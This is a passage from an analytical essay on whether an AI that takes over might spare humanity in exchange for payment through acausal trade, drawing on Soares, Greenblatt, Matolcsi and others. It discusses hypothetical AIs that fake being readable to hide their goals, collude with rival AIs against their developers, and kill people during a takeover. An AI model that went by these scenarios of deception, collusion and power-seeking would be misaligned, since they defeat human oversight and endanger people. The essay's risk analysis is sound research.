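Competition also weakens the humans' bargaining position. A commenter on Soares's argument imagined an AI that wants paperclips and another at a rival laboratory that wants staples. The first laboratory demands half the universe. The paperclip AI can refuse and stay locked up, on the understanding that the staple AI, once released, will give it three-quarters of the universe. The paperclip AI then gets three-quarters instead of half, and the staple AI gets a quarter instead of almost nothing. The two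 AIs can make a deal like this whatever share the humans demand, provided that each can predict the other.

### If humans could check

An AI that would keep its word has good reason to make its mind easy for humans to read, but one that would break its word has even more reason to appear readable. It could hide features of its mind that only a more capable examiner would find. It might offer the humans tools for inspecting it, but they would have to check those too.

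Agents that can read each other's minds have a solution. In work published in 2014, MIRI researchers ran tournaments between programs that could examine each other's source code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. They also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it but defects against certain "suckers". Two superintelligences might be able to do something similar. Humans cannot yet read an AI this way, and a human who releases AIs without being able to tell them apart is much like the programs that PrudentBot exploits.

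Developers would also have to predict the superintelligence that an AI will become, which is harder than understanding the current AI. A young AI may sincerely intend to keep a promise but be wrong about what its successor will do. MIRI compares this to how most adults feel no obligation to keep promises they made at age four, but warns against taking the analogy too far.

Even a reliable promise is useless if the humans and the AI understand it differently. Soares thinks an English phrase such as "do good things" would be far too vague, because the AI would have to translate it into its own concepts and could easily choose a meaning the humans never intended. A promise to spare humans may be easier to specify, but the developers would still have to confirm that the AI's idea of a living, free human matched theirs.

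Soares suspects that anyone who could verify that an AI would keep the bargain could build an aligned AI instead. If developers cannot tell whether an AI will treat them well unconditionally, they are unlikely to be able to tell whether it will do so because of a bargain, which is a more complicated property. If they can tell, they need not offer it half the universe. They could keep the AI suspended on a disk unless it wrote the code for a second AI that they could verify would devote 99.9 per cent of the universe to human values and the rest to paperclips. If it refused, they could try another AI.

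The same commenter doubted that the humans could get such favorable terms. All the AIs the humans might create could adopt a policy of refusing any offer below half, because each would do better on average if they all held out. This objection affects the terms more than the main point, since the humans would still be getting an aligned AI by checking a design. The main point is plausible but unproven. Checking something can be much easier than producing it, and Soares says only that he would mostly bet on the main point.

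### Did earlier work on LDT promise more?

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, thinks Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the belief Soares was arguing against. About fifteen years earlier, Dai and Yudkowsky had argued over "Smart Losers", Dai's essay about the evolution of intelligence. In the essay, smart players can tell which rounds of a game are private and defect in them. Other players come to expect this, so being known to be smart can be a disadvantage.

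Yudkowsky had replied that smart players would anticipate this reaction and cooperate even in private. He argued that when Dai concluded that smart players should defect, Dai was running a small simulation of them in his head, and that they would take this into account. Dai now argued that this implied humans could cooperate with an unaligned superintelligence by building it in the expectation that it would treat them well.

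Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever described advanced LDT agents as friendly to each other. He thought he would have said that they coordinate well with each other, "and not so with us". By "dumb" players he had meant players that could not work out which rounds were private but could otherwise simulate their opponents faithfully. He had not realised that he and Dai were discussing humans. Dai pointed out that the essay mentioned humans in its first paragraph and that Yudkowsky had applied the argument to Dai's own reasoning.

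The old thread supports Dai on this point. But in the same comment, Yudkowsky warned that people who reason incorrectly about such an agent will suffer for it, because the agent can work out that their actions do not really depend on its decision. Dai had similarly said that smart players should defect against players who cannot simulate them. Soares applies this reasoning to the humans who build an AI.

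Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to treating the creation of a superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, because humanity cannot make its choice depend on the AI's. Dai answered that the players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma cannot do so either, since each must act without seeing the other's choice. Yudkowsky introduced the idea that they could still respond to each other through simulation or logical inference.

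They disagreed much less about what humans can do now. Habryka thought an AI would be keen to trade with people who could reliably predict its behaviour, but that gaining this ability might be harder than aligning the AI. Dai thought Yudkowsky had once been too optimistic about such predictions.

### A much smaller share

Greenblatt agrees with Soares about large shares of the universe, but objects that Soares set out to refute the idea that an AI might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies, then spent much of the argument on whether it would leave them half the universe. Greenblatt thinks a misaligned AI is somewhat likely to spend at least a tiny fraction of its resources, perhaps between a millionth and a trillionth, on what living humans want. He thinks Soares almost concedes this by the end.

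The inequality is easier to satisfy when the humans ask for a smaller share. If they ask for a trillionth of the universe, (p − q)/p has to exceed only a trillionth. Soares considers an even smaller request, a single star system, which he takes to be about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. He thinks the AI could become confident enough to refuse even this. After taking over, it could scan the developers' brains to study how they made their decision, and it might find that they had never looked at the part of its mind that mattered. To be confident enough to refuse, it would need about as much evidence as the results of 80 coin tosses provide.

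Soares describes this as a guess, and it is a bold one, because the AI would also have to be almost certain that its own reasoning was correct. But a slight dependence would not necessarily help the humans. Another commenter suggested that some AIs might see faint logical connections between their decisions and almost everything else, including the decision to release them. The commenter thought this would give humans some influence over the AI but no way to direct it. If the developers happened to be slightly more likely to release an AI that would betray them, p − q would be negative.

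Greenblatt's objection is stronger if someone other than the creators makes the offer. In the rocks example, other agents could protect the rocks only by offering the AI more than it would gain by exploiting them. Soares doubts that all the aliens together could offer half a universe, but a single rich civilisation could offer the AI enough to spare a planet. That civilisation could be far more capable than the creators, and no competitor would be rushing it into a decision. But it would still have to distinguish an AI that would spare its creators from one that only looks as though it would.

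## What sparing humans would cost the AI, and what humans would get

In the examples so far, the AI gives up one planet to spare humans. How much it actually loses depends on what it leaves them and on what it wants, and most of the loss probably comes from lost time rather than from giving up Earth itself.

### What counts as sparing

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi offers ten planets to an AI that leaves people free on Earth for at least a billion years, interfering only to stop them from wiping themselves out. He would reduce the reward in proportion to how many people the AI killed during its takeover. He would give two planets if it permanently left only some population alive and free, or if it killed everyone physically but ran uploads, digital copies of their minds, provided that the copies were conscious in much the same way as the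 originals.

Greenblatt describes a case in between in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He suggests that an AI with only a weak reason to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people survived in shelters. It could also scan everyone's brain and store the scans without running them, in case somebody later wanted to buy them.

Greenblatt counts a scan that nobody runs as a death. He also counts uploading someone without consent as a death, unless the person would accept it on reflection. Commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disagreed about how people would see uploading. One thought most would choose it over a poor life in a shelter, though perhaps without giving real consent. Another expected many religious people to prefer an ordinary death to life as a digital exhibit in an alien zoo.

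An agent that rewards the AI for sparing humans therefore has to specify which outcome it wants, because the AI has every reason to choose the one that earns the reward while giving up the least. The table is based on Greenblatt's guesses about how much the AI would have to give up for each outcome.

| What the AI does | What humans get | Cost, as a share of all the resources the AI could reach |
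|---|---|---|
| Leaves Earth habitable | Free lives at home | Probably under one part in a billion |
| Moves people into shelters | Physical survival without a biosphere | Less than leaving Earth habitable |
| Runs uploads | Digital lives, perhaps unwanted | About one part in a trillion, possibly less |
| Stores brain scans | Nothing, unless someone runs them | Less than running uploads |
| Adds a whole star some decades later | Room to grow | Far below 10⁻²⁰ on top of keeping people alive until then |

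The AI would give up less by handing humans a star than by leaving them Earth, because it can hand over a star once its expansion is well under way, whereas it has to decide what to do with Earth at the very start.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

Suppose the AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors but leaves a gap so that light still reaches Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky puts the cost at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or about one part in 2.2 billion. This is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance:

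πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where r is Earth's radius, 6,400 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, 150 million kilometres.

The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not give you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. He was answering people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The analogy works against them, since hardly missing something is not a reason to give it away. But the sparing argument does give the AI a reason, so the AI's situation is more like Arnault's if a stranger offered him $770 for the $77.

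A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 gigawatts in total. That is about four millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth, which Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Ord also estimates that the affectable universe, the region that a signal leaving Earth today could ever reach, contains about 20 billion galaxies and gives out about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Earth's sunlight is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of that, so if sunlight were all the AI gave up by sparing humans, almost anything it got in return would make up for the loss.

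### Why a slow start costs more than a planet

A superintelligence that has just taken over has only one planet's industry. Its fastest way to expand may be to turn Earth into a factory for space probes, which would probably make it uninhabitable. To spare Earth, the AI would have to restrain its industry there or build its main base elsewhere, such as on Mars, and either could delay its first launches. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation already spanning a star system could launch the colonisation of the whole reachable universe fairly easily. If so, the early stage, when the AI still depends on Earth, may account for much of the delay.

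The AI would lose resources by delaying, because the universe is expanding. Ord calculates that about three galaxies become permanently unreachable every year, which he describes as "thousands of stars every second". At that rate, Matolcsi's ten planets would not make up for a hundredth of a second of delay, even if each planet were worth as much as a star.

If the AI delayed its expansion by a year, it would lose only about one part in 5 billion of the affectable universe. If it waited a million years, it would lose about 0.02 per cent. Matolcsi uses Ord's annual figure but adds that the AI might also lose territory to aliens expanding towards it. He thinks the nearest aliens are at least 100 million light years away, so he puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million.

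That bound is slightly too low. Suppose aliens surround Earth at exactly that distance. If everyone sets out at the same time and travels at nearly the speed of light, the borders form 50 million light years from Earth. If the AI starts a year late, the borders form half a light year closer, and it loses about three parts in 100 million of its territory, because a small percentage decrease in a sphere's radius reduces its volume by about three times that percentage. The correction makes little difference to the argument, but rival aliens could make the AI's loss from sparing humans more than a hundred times as large as Ord's figure alone suggests.

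Greenblatt thinks the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then pause, probably for less than a month, while it moved people into them. He expects that leaving Earth habitable would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one. At Ord's rate, the AI would lose 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the affectable universe in a three-year delay, which fits Greenblatt's estimate of under a billionth. At Matolcsi's upper rate, it would lose 3 × 10⁻⁸.

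The AI might have waited for some of this time anyway. Matolcsi expects a sensible AI to take time to make sure its successors will share its goals before it launches probes it can't recall. Ord similarly argues that a year's wait is worthwhile for a civilisation if it improves the chance of success, or the speed of the spacecraft, by even one part in 5 billion. If the AI would have waited anyway, it would lose little by leaving Earth alone in the meantime.

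The same arithmetic can give the AI a reason not to spare humans. If leaving them alive adds a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI loses everything, perhaps because they build a rival, its expected loss is as large as from a five-year delay. An AI in complete control could probably reduce the risk below that level, but one that had only just taken over might be less sure that it could.

### How the AI's goals change the price

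An AI with linear values, which cares about every paperclip equally, counts these losses in full. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* used this to question whether a slight concern for humans would save them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might like having humans around and still prefer an extra galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, strong enough that the AI would give up a billionth of its resources. He thinks such concern is plausible because minds can care about how they treat existing beings as well as the final arrangement of matter.

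An offer from agents in another world avoids this dispute, because a linear AI can accept more paperclips without liking humans. But the offer has to compensate the AI for the delay as well as the planet, so those agents would have to give up a share of their universe instead of a few planets.

AIs can also have diminishing returns, so that each extra unit of resources matters less to them than the one before. The research organisation Forethought proposes training AIs this way in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). Such an AI might prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Forethought recommends the utility function

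u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth and α controls how quickly its returns diminish. However rich the AI becomes, u never rises above 1.

Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar and a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning the universe. Humans offer the AI x dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that they will pay. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50,

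which is true once x reaches about $394. On the same odds, a linear AI would demand about 98 per cent of the universe. Forethought intends these deals for AIs that might fail to take over, and accepts that they would not hold back an AI that was almost certain to win.

After a takeover, this kind of caution can work against humans. Earth is now the certain gain, and the distant payment is the gamble. In the earlier example, the chance of payment was p = 0.35 for sparing and q = 0.15 for killing. If the AI has Forethought's utility function and counts distant resources as part of its wealth, then no payment is large enough unless the cost of sparing, c, satisfies

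e^(αc) < (1 − q) / (1 − p) ≈ 1.31.

With α at 0.01, the AI would give up at most about $27 worth of resources, whatever anyone offered. But an AI that owns most of the universe is already so close to its maximum utility that losing Earth would barely lower it, so even a very faint liking for humans could be enough to save them.

An AI that wants only to survive, or to finish one large but limited task, has little use for an extra planet. Matolcsi thinks humans could negotiate a much better deal with it, especially if it fears that someone is simulating it and might switch it off. For an AI like this, the main downside of sparing humans is the danger they pose to it.

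Yudkowsky doubts that AIs will be so easily satisfied. If one escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also find that building a successor that wasn't lazy took the least effort. And if training gives an AI a hundred desires, he expects at least one to be open-ended enough that a little more energy always helps. This last argument seems the strongest, because a single such desire would give the AI a use for Earth's sunlight even if the other ninety-nine were satisfied.

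An impatient AI could lose much more by sparing humans. At Ord's rate, a patient AI would lose about one part in 60 billion of what it could otherwise gain if it were delayed by a month. Greenblatt considers an AI that cares so much about the near future that it would lose more than one part in a million, at least 60,000 times as much. A small motive to spare humans would not be enough for that AI. But he notes that it would also have less reason to take over, since much of what it wanted would have lost its value by the time it won. AIs racing one another for resources could face similarly large losses, because an AI that was briefly delayed might lose a large share of the total.

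### How many people might die

Greenblatt turned these considerations into a forecast, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people now living to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent.

He divides the danger into three parts, starting with industrial expansion. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they care or because someone else compensates them. He thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that a small motive would be enough, so the chance of both is about 70 per cent. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

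AIs might also want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. Greenblatt puts the chance of many deaths from this cause at 8 per cent and of extinction at 4 per cent. The last part is the takeover itself. Provided that expansion does not cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Combining all three, he estimates that 35 per cent of people would die even if humanity survived, which gives

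0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Greenblatt later became more pessimistic. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent, and of the chance of something like extinction to about 25 per cent. He still gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would provide enough reason to keep humans alive, if the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers them more for a different outcome. A reader on Redwood Research's site put the chance that trade with successful human branches would give an AI such a motive at 1 per cent. These last two figures are not directly comparable, since Greenblatt's includes trade with aliens and assumes that the AIs are interested, and there are no data to show which is closer to the truth.

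Even an AI that fully accepts the sparing argument might kill a great many people while seizing power. Suppose it expects to receive a ten-millionth of a universe for sparing humans, a share that Matolcsi thinks people could give. If killing a billion people would raise its chance of winning its own universe by one in a million, the killing would be worth ten times the whole reward to the AI. Matolcsi accepts that deducting planets for each death would not prevent this. He expects that the AI wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would bomb the United States if that brought it closer to victory. He also endorses Paul Christiano's estimate that an AI takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions. Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he wrote that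 if humanity permanently loses control of a superintelligence, "most people could die".

It is unclear whether mass killing would help an AI take over. One commenter on Greenblatt's forecast thought that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would release a lethal virus once it had enough robots to manage without people, because survivors could launch missiles or build a competing AI. Greenblatt answered that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that if an AI were gaining power gradually, killing people might only provoke stronger resistance. Another commenter objected that coup leaders, unlike an AI, need people to rule over.

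Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AIs are relatively weak, because they would find it harder to win without killing people. He also expects more if there are many AIs, because mass killing is then more likely to benefit at least one of them. He thinks AIs could probably work out what distant agents would offer in return for sparing humans before their industry made Earth uninhabitable. A weak AI in a hurry to win might start killing before working this out.

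## Payments from worlds where alignment succeeded

If humans built a superintelligence that shared their goals, they would have the resources of galaxies to trade with, and some of them would remember being afraid that it would kill them. Defenders of the sparing argument discuss these humans more than any other potential payers. They propose a trade in which humans in branches where alignment succeeded reward the AIs in branches where it failed, provided that those AIs would spare their own humans.

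### What a planet costs

The rarer success is, the more the successful branches have to offer. Let w be the share of measure in which alignment succeeds, and 1 − w the share in which it fails. Let f be the fraction of failures that produce a given type of AI, such as the paperclip AI. In each successful branch, people draw one type at random, giving each type the same probability it has among the failures. If they predict that an AI of that type would spare its creators, they make R planets' worth of whatever it wants.

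An AI of this type that spares its creators gives up c planets in a share (1 − w) × f of the measure. It receives R planets in a share w × f. It comes out ahead when

w × f × R > (1 − w) × f × c, or R > ((1 − w) / w) × c.

The fraction f cancels, so persuading a rare type of AI takes no more resources than persuading a common one. If the AI gives up one planet by sparing its creators and alignment succeeds in 20 per cent of branches, the winners have to give up more than 4 planets in return. If alignment succeeds in 0.1 per cent, they have to give up more than 999. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Turchin guessed that alignment succeeds about 10 per cent of the time and suggested giving ten planets for one, which is one more than the AI would need to break even.

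The lottery answers Soares's objection to trade between branches. He argued that if 1 per cent of humanity's branches survive, the other 99 per cent are split among AIs with different goals. Perhaps 1 per cent make paperclips, 1 per cent make giant gold obelisks, and so on, and the survivors will struggle to work out which AI killed their counterparts. If there are 99 equally common types, each gives up a planet in 1 per cent of the measure, and the survivors draw it in a ninety-ninth of their 1 per cent. To break even, it needs 99 planets each time it is drawn, the same number that a single type would need if it were responsible for every failure.

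Another commenter imagined 2¹⁰⁰ possible types of AI and calculated that paying all of them would take more planets than the universe could supply. Matolcsi replied that the winners in each branch can spin "a big quantum wheel" and pay only the type that comes up, so that every type gets its share across all the winning branches. The wheel's odds must be close to the true distribution of types, which takes great skill at prediction. Matolcsi expects the winners to manage this by simulating how such AIs come to be built. Greenblatt thought the trade could work even without a multiverse, if the AI is updateless and has reasonable prior beliefs.

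The formula so far assumes that a winning branch that draws the AI's type always pays it for sparing and never pays it for killing. If the chances are p and q instead, the price rises to

R > ((1 − w) / w) × c / (p − q).

When p − q is a half, an AI facing a 20 per cent success rate wants more than 8 planets.

### Seventy-five coin tosses

Soares's main objection is that w may be far smaller than people's forecasts suggest. Someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of success need not believe that 20 per cent of the branches starting from today succeed. You might also give a large number a 20 per cent chance of being prime before you check, even though the answer is the same in every branch. Soares guesses that humanity's success or failure is similarly "grossly overdetermined". If so, either almost every branch succeeds, leaving the winners hardly anyone to rescue, or almost none does,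 leaving hardly any winners to reward the AIs for sparing people.

Soares illustrated this with a humanity that is 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success. Each coincidence halves the measure of the branches that succeed, so w is 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. *if stars were given out today*, a rough calculation of how many stars each person might get, estimates that the affectable universe contains about 2 × 10²¹ stars. A winning branch that gave up all of them in the trade would offer the AI the equivalent of about a twentieth of a star. Soares picked 75 because it is roughly the point where the winners can no longer offer the equivalent of a whole star, and he did not mean it as an estimate of humanity's chances.

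Matolcsi doubts that the near future is so settled. A war over Taiwan could halt the production of AI chips, and he thinks many other accidents could matter. His more important reply is that the winners could come from branches that split off 200 years ago, when far more was undecided. He requires only a civilisation similar enough to ours that some of its members were unsure whether alignment would work and thought of the same trade.

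Soares agrees that an earlier split gives better odds, because quantum accidents over several decades change who is born. But he sees a trade-off between survival and concern for the victims. People in branches that split off at the last moment would think of the victims as themselves, but nearly all the people in those branches die too. People in branches that split off long ago survive more often, but they have many more doomed populations to care about. Matolcsi answers that only the ratio of winning to losing branches matters. The lottery supports his answer, because the winners can draw a doomed population at random just as they draw an AI, and the number of different populations cancels out.

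An earlier split weakens the winners' personal motive to rescue us. A branch that split off in 1824 contains nobody who is alive in ours, so its people would be rescuing strangers. Greenblatt considered branches that split 35 years ago. Many people would exist in both and might care about the other versions of themselves and their children. He guessed that they would value these people at least a tenth as much as if the branches had never diverged.

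Greenblatt also argued that w must be well above 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares works on AI safety, so he presumably thinks that if he had never been born, the risk of takeover would be at least one part in 10 billion higher. His birth depended on quantum accidents about 35 years ago. Similar accidents could have produced other people as useful as him, so at least about one branch in 10 billion should succeed. For branches that split only ten years ago, Greenblatt imagined an accident that spared Soares an illness and gave him one more week of work, which lowers the figure to about one in 10 trillion.

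This argument is weaker than it looks, and Greenblatt admitted it was messy. The benefit Soares expects from his work is an average over everything he is unsure about, and it could come entirely from the possibility that humanity's fate is still undecided. If humanity is doomed, the share of branches that succeed could be much smaller than this average suggests. Matolcsi asked why anyone who believed this would work on AI safety instead of buying malaria nets. Soares replied that even in a fully deterministic universe, someone would have reason to try as long as they did not know the outcome.

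By the end of the exchange, their disagreement was smaller than it had seemed. Soares explained that he had meant 2⁻⁷⁵ to apply most clearly to people who can already hear the AI's factories approaching. If the quantum accidents could begin in 2024, his best guess was still that saving humanity would take more than 75 of them, but he was not confident in this. If they could begin 50 years earlier, he thought 75 would very likely be enough.

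That still leaves an enormous range of possible values for w, much of it too low for the trade to work. At Ord's rate, the AI loses one part in 5 billion of the affectable universe for each year it waits, and the winners have to compensate it for that loss at the same exchange rate as for a planet.

| Share of branches that succeed | Planets owed for each planet given up | Share of a winning branch's universe owed for a year's delay |
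|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | More than 1 | One part in 5 billion |
| 20 per cent | More than 4 | One part in 1.25 billion |
| 0.1 per cent | More than 999 | One part in 5 million |
| One in a billion | About a billion | A fifth |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | About 4 × 10²² | More than 7 trillion universes |

If Greenblatt's one in 10 billion were correct, each winning branch would owe two universes for a year's delay. He conceded that such odds would be "rough from a trade perspective". So even if his argument refutes the claim that humanity is 75 coincidences from success, it does not show that the trade would work. For a year's delay to cost the winners no more than a thousandth of what they own, at least one branch in about 5 million has to succeed. Matolcsi's 200-year head start might produce that rate, but nobody has a good way of estimating it. Soares doubts that humanity survives in as many as 1 per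 cent of the branches that have split off in the past 12,000 years. A rate of 1 per cent would be ample, though, since the winners would then owe about one part in 50 million of what they own for a year's delay.

### Would the winners want to pay?

Matolcsi accepts that the trade is a bad deal for total utilitarians, who want as much happy life as possible and value each additional planet of it equally. Suppose the AI gives up exactly one planet by sparing humans. The winners give up R planets in a share w of the measure, and humans keep one planet in a share 1 − w. The utilitarians gain only if 1 − w is greater than w × R, but the AI gains only if 1 − w is less than w × R, so no value of R benefits both. The AI also loses from delay, which raises the R it needs.

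The trade therefore depends on winners who value Earth's survival in a losing world more than the same amount of resources in their own universe. They might have diminishing returns to resources, so that losing one galaxy matters little to them, or they might care particularly about the people who would otherwise die. Matolcsi says he would give up a galaxy in the worlds where humanity wins to keep Earth in the worlds where it loses. If success and failure were equally common, that would compensate an AI for about four months' delay, at Ord's rate of three galaxies lost per year.

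Soares suspects that the winners have increasing returns to resources. He guesses that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, just as two people can have more fun in one room than in two separate rooms. On this view, the winners would be foolish to split their resources between branches, even if arranging the trade took no resources. They could get half a universe of fun by keeping the half they would have turned into paperclips.

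Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, called this "astronomically wrong". She thinks a tiny fraction of the universe would satisfy nearly all her preferences. In her view, company is better than solitude, but the benefit of adding more people falls quickly beyond the number anyone can know well, so two rooms of a trillion people each are almost as good as one room of two trillion. She would choose a certain utopia of 100 million people, including herself and her loved ones, over a 99 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of anything at all.

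Another commenter objected that Kosoy had confused whether she would enjoy meeting people with whether it is good that they exist. He said that if the universe held two planets with no way to travel between them, he would still strongly prefer that nobody was being tortured on the other one. Kosoy replied that even someone who cares about everybody impartially might care less about each additional person. But she also said that things matter to her only if they have some causal connection to her life.

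That last point makes it less obvious that Kosoy would pay. She would easily have the resources to rescue humans in a losing branch, but they have no causal connection to her. Her reason for such a sacrifice would be reciprocity, because she would want distant people to do the same for her and her loved ones if their positions were reversed. The commenter who cares about the other planet has a more direct reason to pay, although if his returns don't diminish, the same calculation applies to him as to the total utilitarians.

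Even people who want to help may prefer to do so in their own branch. Habryka was unsure whether he would rather save humanity in a losing branch or recreate Earth in his own, which seemed much easier. Another commenter proposed simulating many possible worlds, finding people who were about to die and giving them a new life in the winners' universe, without giving the AI anything in return. This saves people only if a copy in one branch makes up for a death in another.

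Matolcsi told a commenter who made a similar point that they were probably right and that such arguments had made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism. But he compares his moral views to a parliament, and the common-sense members, who don't want his friends and their children to be killed, still hold far more than one seat in a hundred million. So he is happy to let them spend a hundred-millionth of his resources. He also found it strange that people who warn parents that AI will kill their children would not set aside a billionth of the universe to prevent it.

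A small group could pay without the rest of humanity agreeing. Matolcsi imagines dividing the universe equally among everyone now alive. Eighty people would then own one part in 100 million of it, which is his upper limit for what an AI loses by delaying a year. The payment would have to be larger if failures outnumbered successes. Under a division by present wealth instead, *if stars were given out today* calculates that each dollar would bring its owner about 4.4 million stars. At Ord's rate, a group would need about $360,000 in combined wealth to cover a year's delay if 20 per cent of branches succeed, and about $90 million if 0.1 per cent do.

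By these sums, a handful of committed people would seem to have enough resources to make the trade, provided that they control their own shares. Nobody would make it if a single authority decided how to use the universe, or if everybody's values eventually converged on total utilitarianism. Matolcsi thinks that a future would not be very good if it lacked even a small dissenting faction or prevented one from acting. That is a reason to hope that such factions will survive and be free to act, but it gives an AI little evidence that they will.

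### Promises made in fear

The winners are already safe by the time they have to pay. A winner who follows CDT may decide to keep the planets, because paying cannot cause an AI in another branch to do anything. A winner who follows EDT can treat paying as evidence that winners generally pay, and therefore that AIs elsewhere have predicted this and spared their humans. Premise 1 concerns how the AI reasons, but the argument also depends on how the humans reason. They need either an acausal decision theory or some other reason to pay, such as a promise.

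Matolcsi wanted to make a promise because he did not trust his future self. He now fears that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a few planets seems a small sacrifice. A million years after a good outcome, he might have become an "enlightened total utilitarian" who considers it a bad deal. He described his commitment as his present self yelling at his future self to bail the others out anyway.

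Wei Dai, in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, did not see why people's future selves would listen to their present ones, since nothing anyone does today can bind people after a superintelligence arrives. A child might vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, but the adult would ignore the vow. Matolcsi thought this example helped his own case, because he expected that the adult would usually keep a solemn childhood promise to spend only a hundred-millionth of the fortune that way. Ben Pace, another commenter, had known adults who made such commitments to themselves, but he would not believe most people who said they would follow through.

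Dai had two answers. First, people today might honour an old promise because they are unsure whether they owe something to their former selves, but people in the future probably won't think they do. Second, a hundred-millionth seems trivial to us partly because we run out of useful ways to spend money. Future utilitarians who can turn every extra planet into something they value won't run out, so they will feel the loss much more.

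The second answer is more damaging because Matolcsi's defence relies on the payment seeming small to the person who makes it. This answer applies less to people like Kosoy, who expect their preferences to remain easy to satisfy. The promise is therefore more credible from them, though they would need it least, than from someone who expects to become a total utilitarian.

Turchin suggested that an AI would put the chance of the winners keeping their word at about a half and still accept the deal. The winners would then have to offer twice as much, which they could do if success were reasonably common. But Turchin uses a half only because nobody knows the chance, and an AI that understood human psychology well could estimate a much lower one. Greenblatt thought that promises in advance mattered only under fairly narrow assumptions, because people who care as much about other branches as about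 their own can decide later to compensate the AI.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a different reason for caution. He considers acausal trade "potentially really scary" and advised people to promise only that they would think carefully about the scheme after a superintelligence arrives, and carry it out if it still seemed good. Matolcsi worried that his future self would think carefully and then back out, so he promised that if humanity wins and he is alive to see it, he will remember how frightening the time before was. He also promised to then argue for the scheme and, if necessary, spend a significant fraction of his own resources on it, unless someone has found a serious objection unknown today.

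Nelson had tried to solve the same problem in 2007 with an "Open Promise", published on the same blog as *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*. People who make it promise that, after a superintelligence arrives, they will ask an AI to look for promises that would have been worth making beforehand, and will then fulfil one of the best. This means they don't have to choose a particular scheme in advance. If the AI finds no such promises, they owe nothing.

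Nelson limited which promises the AI could choose. A promise must require no action before superintelligence arrives, require nothing blatantly unethical afterwards, and use no more than about 0.00001 of humanity's resources. Committing to it in advance must also have raised humanity's expected utility by a factor of at least 0.00001. Lowering the chance of destruction from 50 per cent to just under 49.9995 per cent would be enough. When comparing promises, the AI would generally give more weight to the benefit than to the cost.

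The spending limit is generous for this trade. At Ord's rate, a hundred-thousandth of the universe would be enough to trade for a year's delay even if only one branch in 50,000 succeeded. At Matolcsi's upper rate, it would be enough if at least about one in 1,000 did. The open wording also deals with Shlegeris's worry, because nobody has to commit today to a scheme that later turns out to be dangerous. But it also makes evasion easier. Nelson's own later list of possible failures includes people eventually fulfilling a vague promise in some "trivial and maximally convenient" way that does nothing for the humans it was meant to save.

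## Insurance between civilisations that do not yet know their fate

If AI takes over in nearly every branch of human history, the people in the few branches that escape will lack the resources to rescue the rest, however much they want to. Other species might have avoided takeover more often. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt began by supposing that evolved life controls about 1 per cent of the multiverse and spends a millionth of its resources on saving strangers from their AIs. That comes to one part in 100 million, which at Ord's rate would compensate an AI for a delay of about 50 years.

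Soares was willing to assume the 1 per cent, but he doubted that aliens would spend so much on species unlike themselves. He also saw no reason in decision theory for them to rescue the "particularly foolish and doomed" ones. Greenblatt conceded part of this and suggested that civilisations could instead insure one another out of self-interest.

### How the pact works

Suppose a civilisation badly wants to survive but does not yet know whether it will keep control of its AI. It adopts a policy that, if it keeps control, it will use some of its planets for what AIs elsewhere want in return for their sparing their creators, provided that those creators would have done the same for others. Civilisations in the same position adopt the same policy without ever communicating. Once the survivors are rich, they work out which civilisations lost control, which of those would have followed the policy,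 and what the AIs that took over want. They offer nothing to protect a civilisation that would have kept all its planets for itself.

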